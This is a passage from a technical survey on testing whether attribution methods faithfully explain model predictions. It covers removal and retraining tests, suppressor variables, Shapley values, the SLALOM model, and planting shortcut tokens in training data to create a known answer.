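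Neither number means much without a comparison, because removing almost anything can lower the output. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each selection with 50 random selections of the same size. In one test, on the written reasoning steps of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the selected steps scored 0.95 on *ERASER*'s comprehensiveness measure, which alone would suggest an excellent explanation, but they beat only 19% of random selections.

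Insertion and deletion tests can also disagree. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that attributions beat random orderings for 91% of predictions in a deletion test but 78% in an insertion test. Conservation error, the error in the attributions' total, correlated only weakly with the deletion result (−0.26) and the insertion result (−0.22).

### What to put in the gap

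Basu and Chakraborty give the example of a classifier that labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with 78% confidence. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and this same selection scores differently in two tests. Deleting all the other words leaves the confidence at 72%, and the selection beats 92% of random selections. Filling the gaps with words from other reviews produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which lowers the confidence to 61%, and the selection beats only 68% of random selections.

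They also found large differences of this kind in trained models. They tested attention and gradient scores for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. When words were deleted, attention beat 86.4% of random selections and gradients beat 83.7%. When words were replaced instead, attention fell to 42.6% while gradients stayed at 83.4%. A researcher who used only deletion would have slightly preferred attention. On IMDB reviews, attention instead rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves very unnatural text.

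These are extreme cases. On short texts, the median gap between deletion and replacement was 1.7 percentage points. The study counts 18 of 56 deletion results as worse than random, mostly for gradients, but some of these, such as 49.4% and 49.6%, are barely below chance.

Replacement words are not neutral either, since they may carry evidence for one label. Basu and Chakraborty filter out the most obvious ones but accept that some will remain. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over every token in the vocabulary. They weight each token by how likely the language model considers it in that position, given the rest of the prompt. The score is

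A = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token unknown)]

This keeps the substitutes realistic, but the score then measures what a word adds to the information in its context, so a predictable word cannot score high however much the response depends on it. Suppose the rest of a prompt makes "York" 99% likely after "New". The average then consists almost entirely of the original prompt, and the score of "York" cannot exceed log(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

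Another approach keeps or removes each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this rewards methods for giving high scores overall. High scores keep more words in the sufficiency version and remove more in the comprehensiveness version, which improves the result in both cases. If two methods score three words as (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.81, 0.25, 0.01), they rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1.07.

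Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words. If the target share is half, α is 1 for the first method and ½ for the second, which makes the two sets of scores equal. With this correction, no method was consistently best at sufficiency on Llama and Mistral models.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that large language models may answer from knowledge stored during training instead of from the text, and that unnatural text can trigger other behavior, such as a refusal. If masking the relevant sentence doesn't change the answer, the model may never have used that sentence, or it may have used the sentence when it was present and relied on stored knowledge when it was masked.

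### Training a new model on the damaged inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar inputs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to recognize the objects, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

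Their remedy is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It scores the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring ones, trains new models on the modified images and measures their accuracy. If the highest-scoring pixels were the useful ones, accuracy should fall more than it does after random replacement.

One experiment used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that wrongly put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the top-ranked features were removed, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove. On photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings.

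Retraining introduces new problems, however:

- The test measures the new models, which may rely on different features from the original.
- The holes themselves can reveal the label, because the new model can see where they are, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If an explanation always selects the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, a new model can classify the reviews perfectly by looking at which end is missing.
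- If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.
- *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is.

It is also expensive. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five models on each.

### Agreement, random weights and human highlights

Some researchers compare attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing one word at a time. These scores would give each word's full effect if every word acted independently, but they miss redundant words. This is one reason why the ranking of AttnLRP and CP-LRP could reverse depending on whether the test removed one word or many.

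Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and methods often share weaknesses. Gradient×Input and leave-one-out, for example, both gave zero to each of two redundant copies. Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, either. The low correlations that Jain and Wallace found imply only that attention, gradients and leave-one-out cannot all be right.

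A different check randomises the model's weights. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a common version, which injects noise into the layers and measures how much the attribution for the same input changes. If a method gives the same attribution for a trained network and a random one, the attribution cannot depend on what the network learned. An edge detector, which Hooker and colleagues used as a control, highlights the outlines of objects and often looks convincing, but it would fail this check because it does not use the model.

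Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. If we reversed the ranking from a method that passes, putting the least important word first, the scores would change just as much when the model's weights changed. The check can therefore rule out methods that don't depend on the model, but it can't distinguish a good ranking from its reverse.

Explanations can be compared with passages that people marked, without altering the text or the model. *ERASER* contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. One of its measures counts an explanation as matching a marked passage if the words they share make up more than half of the words in the two combined. This would be a good test if models used the same evidence as people, but DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with people measures plausibility and does not establish what the model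 relied on.

Basu and Chakraborty compared the two kinds of test for three models on e-SNLI. The correlation between an explanation's overlap with human highlights and how often it beat random selections was between -0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they could not rule out a weak relationship. Their removal test also has its own problems, so the low correlation does not prove that human highlights are the worse guide.

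### Making masks familiar

If the main problem is that models were never trained on text with missing words, one solution is to include such text in training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) did this with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. During fine-tuning, the researchers left half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they picked a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens at random.

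Training on masks did not lower accuracy on normal text across 16 datasets, although it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. With every token masked, ordinary fine-tuned models often did worse than always guessing the most common label. The models trained on masks did about as well as that guess, which is sensible because fully masked text contains no information except its length.

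They also used a statistical test to check whether the masked texts were unfamiliar to the model. The test compared the model's internal vectors for texts masked in order of importance with those for randomly masked texts. Only the models trained on masked texts passed consistently. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

To score an explanation, they masked the top 10% of tokens, recalculated the attributions on the masked text, masked the next 10%, and so on. Recalculating helps when words are redundant, because a second word of praise can rise in the ranking once the first is masked. The table shows the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, so higher is better and a negative score is worse than random. The signed versions separate words that support the label from words that oppose it, while the absolute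 versions ignore the sign. The bAbI-2 dataset is a synthetic question-answering task.

| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient×Input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient×Input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
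| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Much of leave-one-out's lead over integrated gradients on SST2 depends on the sign of the attribution scores. A signed method can mask the praise in a positive review and leave the criticism, which pushes the model towards the wrong label. When both methods ignore the sign, the lead shrinks from 19.8 points to 2.9. Beam search looks directly for the masking order that does best on this test, so its high score is not independent evidence that it explains the model well.

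Training a model on masked inputs makes word removal a fairer test, but the result applies only to that model. A developer who wants to know about a classifier already in use can't simply test a fine-tuned copy. Basu and Chakraborty make the same objection to F-Fidelity, another method that adapts the model to altered inputs before testing it. Madsen and colleagues intend developers to deploy the model they test. Their method also relies on RoBERTa having been pretrained with mask tokens, so it does not apply directly to models like GPT-2 and Llama.

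In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turned this idea into a definition. An attribution is faithful, for a stated set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

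Under this definition, gradients usually fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of large ones. Masking words in an ordinary model's input fails on validity.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the stated interventions. For the earlier function f = 3a + ab, suppose that training covered inputs of zero and that the tolerance is zero. Gradient×Input is then faithful for removing either input alone but not for removing both. Integrated gradients is faithful only for removing both.

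The same paper presents Steerling-8B, a language model trained from start to finish to fill in masked tokens, so inputs with masks resemble its training data. Its score for an input token is the change in the output's logit when a mask replaces that token. This satisfies agreement for single tokens, because the score is the measured effect. The sum of several tokens' scores may still not predict the effect of masking them together.

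### Layer-wise Target Propagation on Llama

Tests of new methods still often use models that never trained on masks. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTP, which starts from the answer token's vector in the unembedding matrix and passes it backward through the network. In each attention head, LTP gives half the weight to the path through the values and a quarter each to the paths through the queries and keys. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector that reaches it.

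They evaluate it with two measures that resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For disruption, they replace the embeddings of the K highest-scoring tokens with zeros and record the probability of the correct answer. For recovery, they do the same with all the other tokens. Each score is the area under the curve of that probability as K varies. Lower scores are better for disruption, and higher scores are better for recovery. The table gives disruption first, then recovery, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Known 1000 consists of factual statements to complete.

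| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |
| Last-layer attention | 5.3 / 24.8 | 22.0 / 82.0 | 79.7 / 91.6 |
| Mean attention | 6.6 / 25.8 | 17.1 / 89.5 | 79.9 / 91.4 |
| Attention rollout | 13.3 / 15.7 | 40.6 / 69.4 | 85.3 / 92.5 |
| Gradient | 12.1 / 22.9 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 84.5 / 84.6 |
| Gradient×Input | 12.6 / 21.3 | 34.1 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 84.3 |
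| Integrated gradients | 9.9 / 24.5 | 17.9 / 79.5 | 81.3 / 92.4 |
| DePass | 9.2 / 25.5 | 19.3 / 78.5 | 85.5 / 69.7 |
| LTP | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |

On SQuAD, mean attention is nearly as good as LTP and has slightly lower disruption. The answer is usually in one short span of the passage, so a method does well if it finds that span. On IMDb, the gap between recovery and disruption is 30.2 for LTP and at most 11.9 for any other method. DePass, which breaks the model's internal vectors into contributions from each token, has a gap of 59.2 on SQuAD but −15.8 on IMDb, far below random.

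The ranking changes because the evidence in a review is spread over many words. Zeroing random tokens leaves the disruption score at 84.4, so the remaining words are usually enough to preserve the prediction. A method has to rank most of the relevant words highly to do well, and finding only the strongest one helps little.

Jantsch and colleagues attribute LTP's lead to its use of both the information that attention moves and the queries and keys that direct it. That cannot be the whole reason, because Gradient×Input also uses both and barely beats random on IMDb. LTP's treatment of normalisation may matter as much. LTP's rules closely resemble those of AttnLRP, from which it takes its softmax rule, but the comparison does not include AttnLRP. The results therefore show that LTP beats older methods on this test, but not that it improves on AttnLRP.

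The researchers acknowledge that zeroing may create unfamiliar inputs. They therefore compared LTP's scores for Llama's 1,024 attention heads with the effects of swapping in each head's output from another prompt, a more natural change. The two measures had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. This supports LTP's scores for heads on the one task they tested, choosing between names, but does not validate the scores for words in the table.

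### Passing the test and missing the mechanism

Biology researchers also use removal tests to choose an explanation method. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) study Transformers that take the activity of a cell's genes as input instead of words. They masked genes in two orders, most important first and least important first, and subtracted the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve, so a higher score is better. The first two models in the table are language models adapted to lists of gene names, and scGPT is a model built for cell data.

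| Model | LRP, constant attention weights | AttnLRP | Gradient×Input | Integrated gradients | Attention rollout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 | −0.600 | 1.160 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 | −0.121 | 0.068 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| scGPT | 4.948 | 5.140 | 0.268 | −1.576 | 0.885 | −0.008 |

Integrated gradients comes close to LRP on one model and does much worse than random on another, so a good result on one Transformer doesn't reliably predict a good result on the next. Which of the two LRP versions does better also varies by model. The researchers used this test to choose the rules for each model, so any bias in the test would carry over into their explanations.

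They then tested LRP against a known answer by simulating cells with 128 genes and a fixed network specifying which genes regulate which. They trained a version of scGPT on this task to predict the effects of altering one gene. LRP's scores for the input genes passed the removal test on this model. Yet the scores were only modestly better than chance at identifying the altered gene's direct targets, and did not show whether that gene raised or lowered their activity.

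LRP may still have described the model correctly, because the model may never have learned the gene network. Averaged over all genes, the model's prediction error was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for predicting the average altered cell. The simulation established how the genes affect one another, but not how the model makes its predictions.

A second experiment showed how easily a weak comparison can make an explanation look better than it is. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues assumed that a biologist knows only which of the six most strongly changed genes are direct targets. After five rounds of training, LRP's scores identified these targets more often than scores from untrained models did. By the end of training, they also beat a comparison with randomly chosen targets. But they did no better on the real network than on shuffled networks in which every gene kept the same number of connections.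 The scores identified genes that changed a lot but did not distinguish direct targets from genes that changed for other reasons.

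## What can count as the true importance of a word?

The gene network in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' simulation described the cells, not the model. The same distinction applies to text. A developer can check by counting whether "eastwood" appears more often in positive reviews, but the count describes the data and doesn't show whether a classifier's output depends on the name. A classifier may ignore an informative word because other words are enough, or it may depend on a word that, by itself, carries no information about the label.

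Anyone who tests an attribution method against a known answer first has to decide whether that answer is about the data or the model. Researchers disagree about this, and even a problem with two inputs shows why.

### An input that helps without being informative

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the following case. A blood test measures a marker of a disease, but noise distorts the measurement. A second measurement records only the noise:

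x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the noise is unrelated to the disease. Guessing from x₂ alone is right half the time. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, guessing from the sign of x₁ is right 84% of the time. The model f = x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and is always right.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable: it is unrelated to the label, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another input. Take a sick patient whose noise is −2. Then x₁ = −1, x₂ = −2 and f = 1. The usual methods give these scores, with zero as the baseline:

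| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient×Input | −1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | 2 |

The last three methods agree because the model is linear, and their scores sum to the output. Yet they give the only positive score to the input that is unrelated to the disease.

Suppressors can also occur in text. Suppose a magazine uses extravagant praise, such as "magnificent", in all its reviews, whether positive or negative. If it publishes equal numbers of each, its name alone does not predict the label. But a classifier given the name can put less weight on "magnificent" in that magazine's reviews, and so classify them more accurately.

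### Is it an error to credit x₂?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that it is. They propose the statistical association property, which requires a method to give an input a nonzero score only if that input, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the label. In the example, x₁ has this association but x₂ does not.

Their reason is that people draw conclusions about the world from attributions. In a medical example from the same group, a disease marker has a different normal level in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as race to remove its influence from another input.

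Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" an input. When the noise changes in the real world, x₁ and x₂ change together, so the model's output, x₁ − x₂, stays the same, but editing only x₂ in the model's input changes the output. Gradients and leave-one-out measure the effect of editing one input, even when the edit produces a combination of inputs that would rarely or never occur.

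Removal tests cannot settle the dispute because they have the same bias. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 84%, so a method that assigns importance to x₂ looks faithful. Retraining without x₂ would not raise the accuracy, since 84% is the best any model can do with x₁ alone.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested the requirement on artificial 8 × 8 pixel images. A pattern that depended on the label covered the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the label, covered the upper left and upper right corners, so the upper right was useful only for cancelling the distraction. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how often each explanation method scored a label-related pixel above an unrelated one, where 0.5 is chance.

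At the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME stayed at about 0.6 and LRP did moderately well. LRP gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left. The best methods came close to a perfect score. One of them, Pattern, scores an input by the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the blood-test example, Pattern gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because the output equals the signal.

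The best methods had an advantage, however, because they used statistics of the training data, and the benchmark defined importance by those statistics. Two of them, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produce a separate map for each image, but each map looked much like the average over all images and barely resembled its own image. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark while revealing little about an individual prediction.

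#### The case for crediting x₂

The opposing view bases importance on how the model behaves. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a nonzero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and the model gives them different outputs. When the model computes x₁ − x₂, changing only x₂ changes the output, so a method that gives x₂ a score of zero violates the axiom.

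A nonzero importance score for x₂ can be useful in practice. If the device that measures x₂ breaks and always returns zero, the model starts to misdiagnose patients. A developer who had seen a score of zero for x₂ would not have expected these errors. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing what influences a model can help with debugging, but argue that it is not enough without knowing the distribution of the training data.

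*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to understand the biology and uses the model only as a tool.

Faithfulness should be judged against the model, and computing x₁ − x₂ requires x₂. Haufe and colleagues are right that a high score for x₂ is no evidence about the disease, so the score should not be read as a medical finding. But their point does not show that the method has misdescribed the model.

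*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) tries to combine the two aims. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input by a linear function and then measures how each feature varies with that function's output among similar training examples. It uses the model's output rather than the true label, because the label would "explain the task, not the model". Even so, the method is designed to give suppressors a score of zero, so it too would hide the effect of the broken device.

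The choice also matters for tests on text. GECOBench, a benchmark from the same group of researchers, consists of sentences about men and women and takes its correct answers from the data.

### When inputs matter only together

A definition based on single inputs can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed two shapes, a T and an L, on noisy images of 64 × 64 pixels. In one version of the task, each shape is either light or dark, and the label depends on whether the two match. Each pixel in either shape is light in half the images of each class, so by itself it is not associated with the label. Taken literally, the association requirement would make the whole image unimportant.

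Clark and colleagues count all the pixels in both shapes as important because they built the task that way. They describe this set as equivalent to the statistical definition, but it is not equivalent for the matching task. They also note that a model might use only some of these pixels, and they would consider that equally correct. Their list of correct pixels therefore contains those that a model could reasonably use.

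The difficulty remains even when the model is the reference. For example, a model might compute a logical AND, f = ab, where a and b are each 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. With both words present, f = 1. Removing either one lowers the output to 0, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1.

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a game among its players, give a different answer. Start with no words and add them one at a time. Record how much the output changes when word i joins, and average this change over all possible orders:

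φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here M is the number of words, R is one of the M! orders of the words, S_R is the set of words that come before word i in R, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present.

For the AND of a and b, whichever word joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each word's average over the two orders is ½. The table also shows a logical OR, which behaves like the earlier function for two redundant copies.

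| Function, both words present | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both words needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| OR: either word enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

As with the earlier function 3a + ab, knowing the formula does not determine how to divide the output among the inputs. Shapley values add up to the total output, but they are the same for a model that needs both words (AND) and a model that needs only one (OR). Leave-one-out distinguishes the two models, but it assigns zero importance to both words in the OR model.

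#### What an absent input means

Shapley values are a natural candidate for ground truth because, for a given v, they are the only scores that satisfy a certain list of axioms. But v depends on what it means for an input to be absent. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices. One replaces the missing input with a fixed reference value. The interventional version averages the output over typical values of the missing input, whatever the other inputs are. The observational version averages only over values that are likely given the inputs that are present. The last two agree in general only if the inputs are independent.

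The patient with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2 shows how far apart these can be. The interventional Shapley values are −1 and 2, the same as leave-one-out. For the observational version, we need the expected output given each set of known inputs:

- With nothing known, it is 0.
- With only x₁ known, it is −0.76, because a low measurement suggests a healthy patient.
- With only x₂ known, it is 0.
- With both known, it is 1.

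If x₁ joins first it adds −0.76, and if it joins second it adds 1, for an average of 0.12. In the same two orders, x₂ adds 1.76 and 0, for an average of 0.88. Chen and colleagues call the observational version "true to the data", yet it gives most of the credit to the input that is unrelated to the disease. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derive this behaviour for the general case. Even people who want attributions to reflect the data have more than one standard of correctness.

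Chen and colleagues tested each version on the kind of question they thought it suited. With a model that predicts loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. For the biological question, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking placed more of those 40 near the top.

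They also trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features the model did receive. This credit might reveal that a model relies indirectly on a feature its developers excluded on purpose. But it is wrong as a description of the model's own calculation, since the model never received body mass index.

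*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) disputes Chen and colleagues' conclusion that most applications call for explaining the model itself. The loan test measures how easily an applicant can change the model's prediction, so it already assumes that the model is what matters. The paper argues that explaining a model apart from the setting in which people use it is unhelpful for judging its effects on them. This is a fair objection to a general preference for explaining the model, but it does not apply to a benchmark meant to measure faithfulness.

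### Can a Transformer be additive at all?

In a linear model, one number per input is at least enough to predict every removal. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that Transformers cannot behave this way. An additive model assigns each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and adds the weights:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ(tᵢ)

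F is the log odds of the positive label, the difference between the two logits. Leemann and colleagues prove that a simplified Transformer cannot match such a function on all sequences up to a given length, whatever its parameters, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word. In "perfect perfect perfect", all the tokens have the same embedding and therefore the same query, key and value. Attention gives each of k tokens a weight of 1/k, and the weighted average of k identical values is that value, so the block's output is the same for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model would have to add the word's weight each time it appears. The same argument applies to every head and, layer by layer, to a model of any depth.

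The result depends on the sequences varying in length, the model having no position vectors, and the special classification token that BERT places before each text counting as an ordinary token. The last assumption matters a good deal because, if every text starts with the same special token, a head that attends equally to all tokens gives that token a share of 1/(n + 1), which determines the number of words n. The head can also carry the average of the word weights. A feed-forward block could then recover the sum, at least approximately, by dividing this average by the special token's share.

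Leemann and colleagues argue that position vectors make little difference in practice, because a network of realistic size could not undo the softmax for every possible sequence. But the construction just described only has to divide one number by another. The theorem therefore does not rule out approximately additive behaviour in BERT, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained models behave additively.

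#### Ten words with assigned scores

To test this, Leemann and colleagues made a dataset from ten words and gave each a fixed score:

| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| the, we, movie, watch | 0 |
| good / ok | 0.6 / −0.6 |
| best / bad | 1.0 / −1.0 |
| perfect / worst | 1.5 / −1.5 |

They drew random sequences of about 15 words, added up the word scores to get the log odds, and drew each label with the resulting probability, so the true log odds were exactly additive. They then trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these sequences and tested them on texts that repeated "perfect". The models' outputs stayed almost constant as the text got longer, whereas a simple fully connected network followed the linear rise in the true log odds fairly well.

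A BERT model with four layers gave these log odds:

| Text | Assigned total | BERT's output |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0 | 0.0 |

No additive model fits the last column. The first two rows require "perfect" to add 2.5 in first position and 0 in second. Since "worst" adds −2.6 in first position, "worst perfect" should give −2.6, but BERT's output is 0. The output behaves more like an average of the words than a sum.

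These texts are unlike the training data, because a random sequence almost never consists only of "perfect". The models might therefore behave more additively on ordinary sequences. Leemann and colleagues also tested 10,000 new ordinary sequences, and the best-fitting linear model still left sizeable errors.

The assigned scores clearly show that a word's importance in the data can differ from its importance to the model. When Leemann and colleagues computed approximate Shapley values for the repeated texts, the fully connected network's values were close to the assigned 1.5 per word. The values for BERT and GPT-2 were above 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. If a second "perfect" adds nothing to BERT's output, scores that shrink as the text grows describe BERT correctly, but they would be counted as errors in a benchmark that uses 1.5 as the right answer.

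### Two numbers for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement for the additive model called SLALOM, which gives each token a value v and an importance s. The output is a weighted average of the values, with weights from a softmax over the importances:

F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

A token's value is the log odds it would produce alone. Its importance determines how strongly that value counts when other tokens are present. Only differences in importance matter, so the method fixes the sum of the importances.

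Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, and "dull" has a value of −2 and an importance of 2. In "the dull", the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the output is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × (−2), or about −1.64. Alone, "the" would push the output towards a positive label, but next to "dull" it adds only 0.12. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern for "the" in an actual movie review.

If a model follows this formula exactly, a researcher can recover both numbers from very short texts. Running each word alone gives its value. Running "the dull" then gives the share of "dull" as (−1.64 − 1)/(−2 − 1) = 0.88, and the difference in importance is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Ten words require 19 runs. In practice the calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the numbers to thousands of outputs.

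On the 10,000 ordinary sequences, SLALOM matched the trained models more closely than a linear model did for all 12 combinations of architecture and depth. The table gives the mean squared error in the log odds for four of these combinations.

| Model | Linear | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.20 |

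The improvement is large for BERT and modest for GPT-2. SLALOM also has about twice as many parameters as the linear model, although a position-dependent additive model with far more parameters did worse than both. The position-dependent model includes the linear model as a special case, so its poor result must partly reflect how the researchers fitted it.

On real reviews, SLALOM's advantage depended on what the test measured. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. One version of SLALOM had up to 70% less error than the next-best method, LRP, but they had fitted that version to the same model's outputs on texts with random deletions, which favored it over LRP. In a test on IMDB that used only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM and approximate Shapley values tied at 0.032 and LRP scored 0.041 (lower is better).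 Giving each token a second score, as SLALOM does, seems to help more with predicting the size of an effect than with ranking the tokens.

SLALOM's two numbers per token describe the competition for attention better than one does, but they cannot describe how one word changes the meaning of another. SLALOM predicts a weighted average of the tokens' values, which can never be higher than the highest value or lower than the lowest. If "not" and "dull" each produce a negative output alone, SLALOM must predict a negative output for "not dull", even if the classifier correctly labels the phrase mildly positive. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover the meaning of phrases.

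### What a benchmark can fairly ask

A benchmark that expects one exact number for each word assumes a rule for dividing the model's output among the words. It can test whether a method follows that rule, but a method that follows a different rule is not necessarily unfaithful. Researchers who want exact numbers need to state the intervention, as the definition from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues requires.

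Asking which words should rank highest requires fewer assumptions than asking how much each word contributes. For the AND, leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree about the amounts, but both rank the two words above any word the function ignores. They do not agree on the ranking for the OR, because leave-one-out gives the two redundant words zero, the same as an ignored word. The safest test therefore has one decisive word and no substitute for it in the text.

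Even then, the label alone does not show what the model relies on. Researchers can change the decisive word, keep the rest of the text fixed and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, a method that gives the word no credit has missed a word the model uses. To show that credit for another word is wrong, they would also have to vary that word in different contexts and find that the output does not change, since the word could be a suppressor.

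By this standard, if a classifier needs both "not" and "dull" to recognise the praise, a benchmark could require both words to rank above "plot". It would have no basis for requiring "not" to rank above "dull".

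## Which methods find shortcuts planted in the training data?

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, which is a rule that gives the right label without doing the intended task, such as judging the tone of a review. They add a new token to some of the training texts, set the labels of those texts according to the token, and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier learns the rule, they know which token an explanation method should rank first.

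### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues use three datasets, SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, each with two labels. SST2's excerpts average about 20 tokens, and IMDB's reviews are about ten times as long. Toxicity consists of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic.

The first step is to choose a shortcut. They test three, using special tokens that do not occur in the original data:

| Shortcut | Rule |
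|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1 |
| Token in context | #0 or #1 sets the label only if a third special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | #0 before #1 means label 0, and #1 before #0 means label 1 |

The two-token rules imitate natural shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means little without the other words and their order.

They then add the shortcut to the data by copying real texts, inserting the tokens at random positions and labeling each copy according to the rule. For example, "the plot is not dull" might become "the #0 plot is not #1 dull", with the label negative. These copies make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also insert single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone does not predict the label.

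They then train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. Two checks must succeed:

- The model trained on the mixed data should be right almost every time, which shows that it learned the rule.
- The model trained on the original data should be right half the time, which shows that the other words do not predict the label in these texts.

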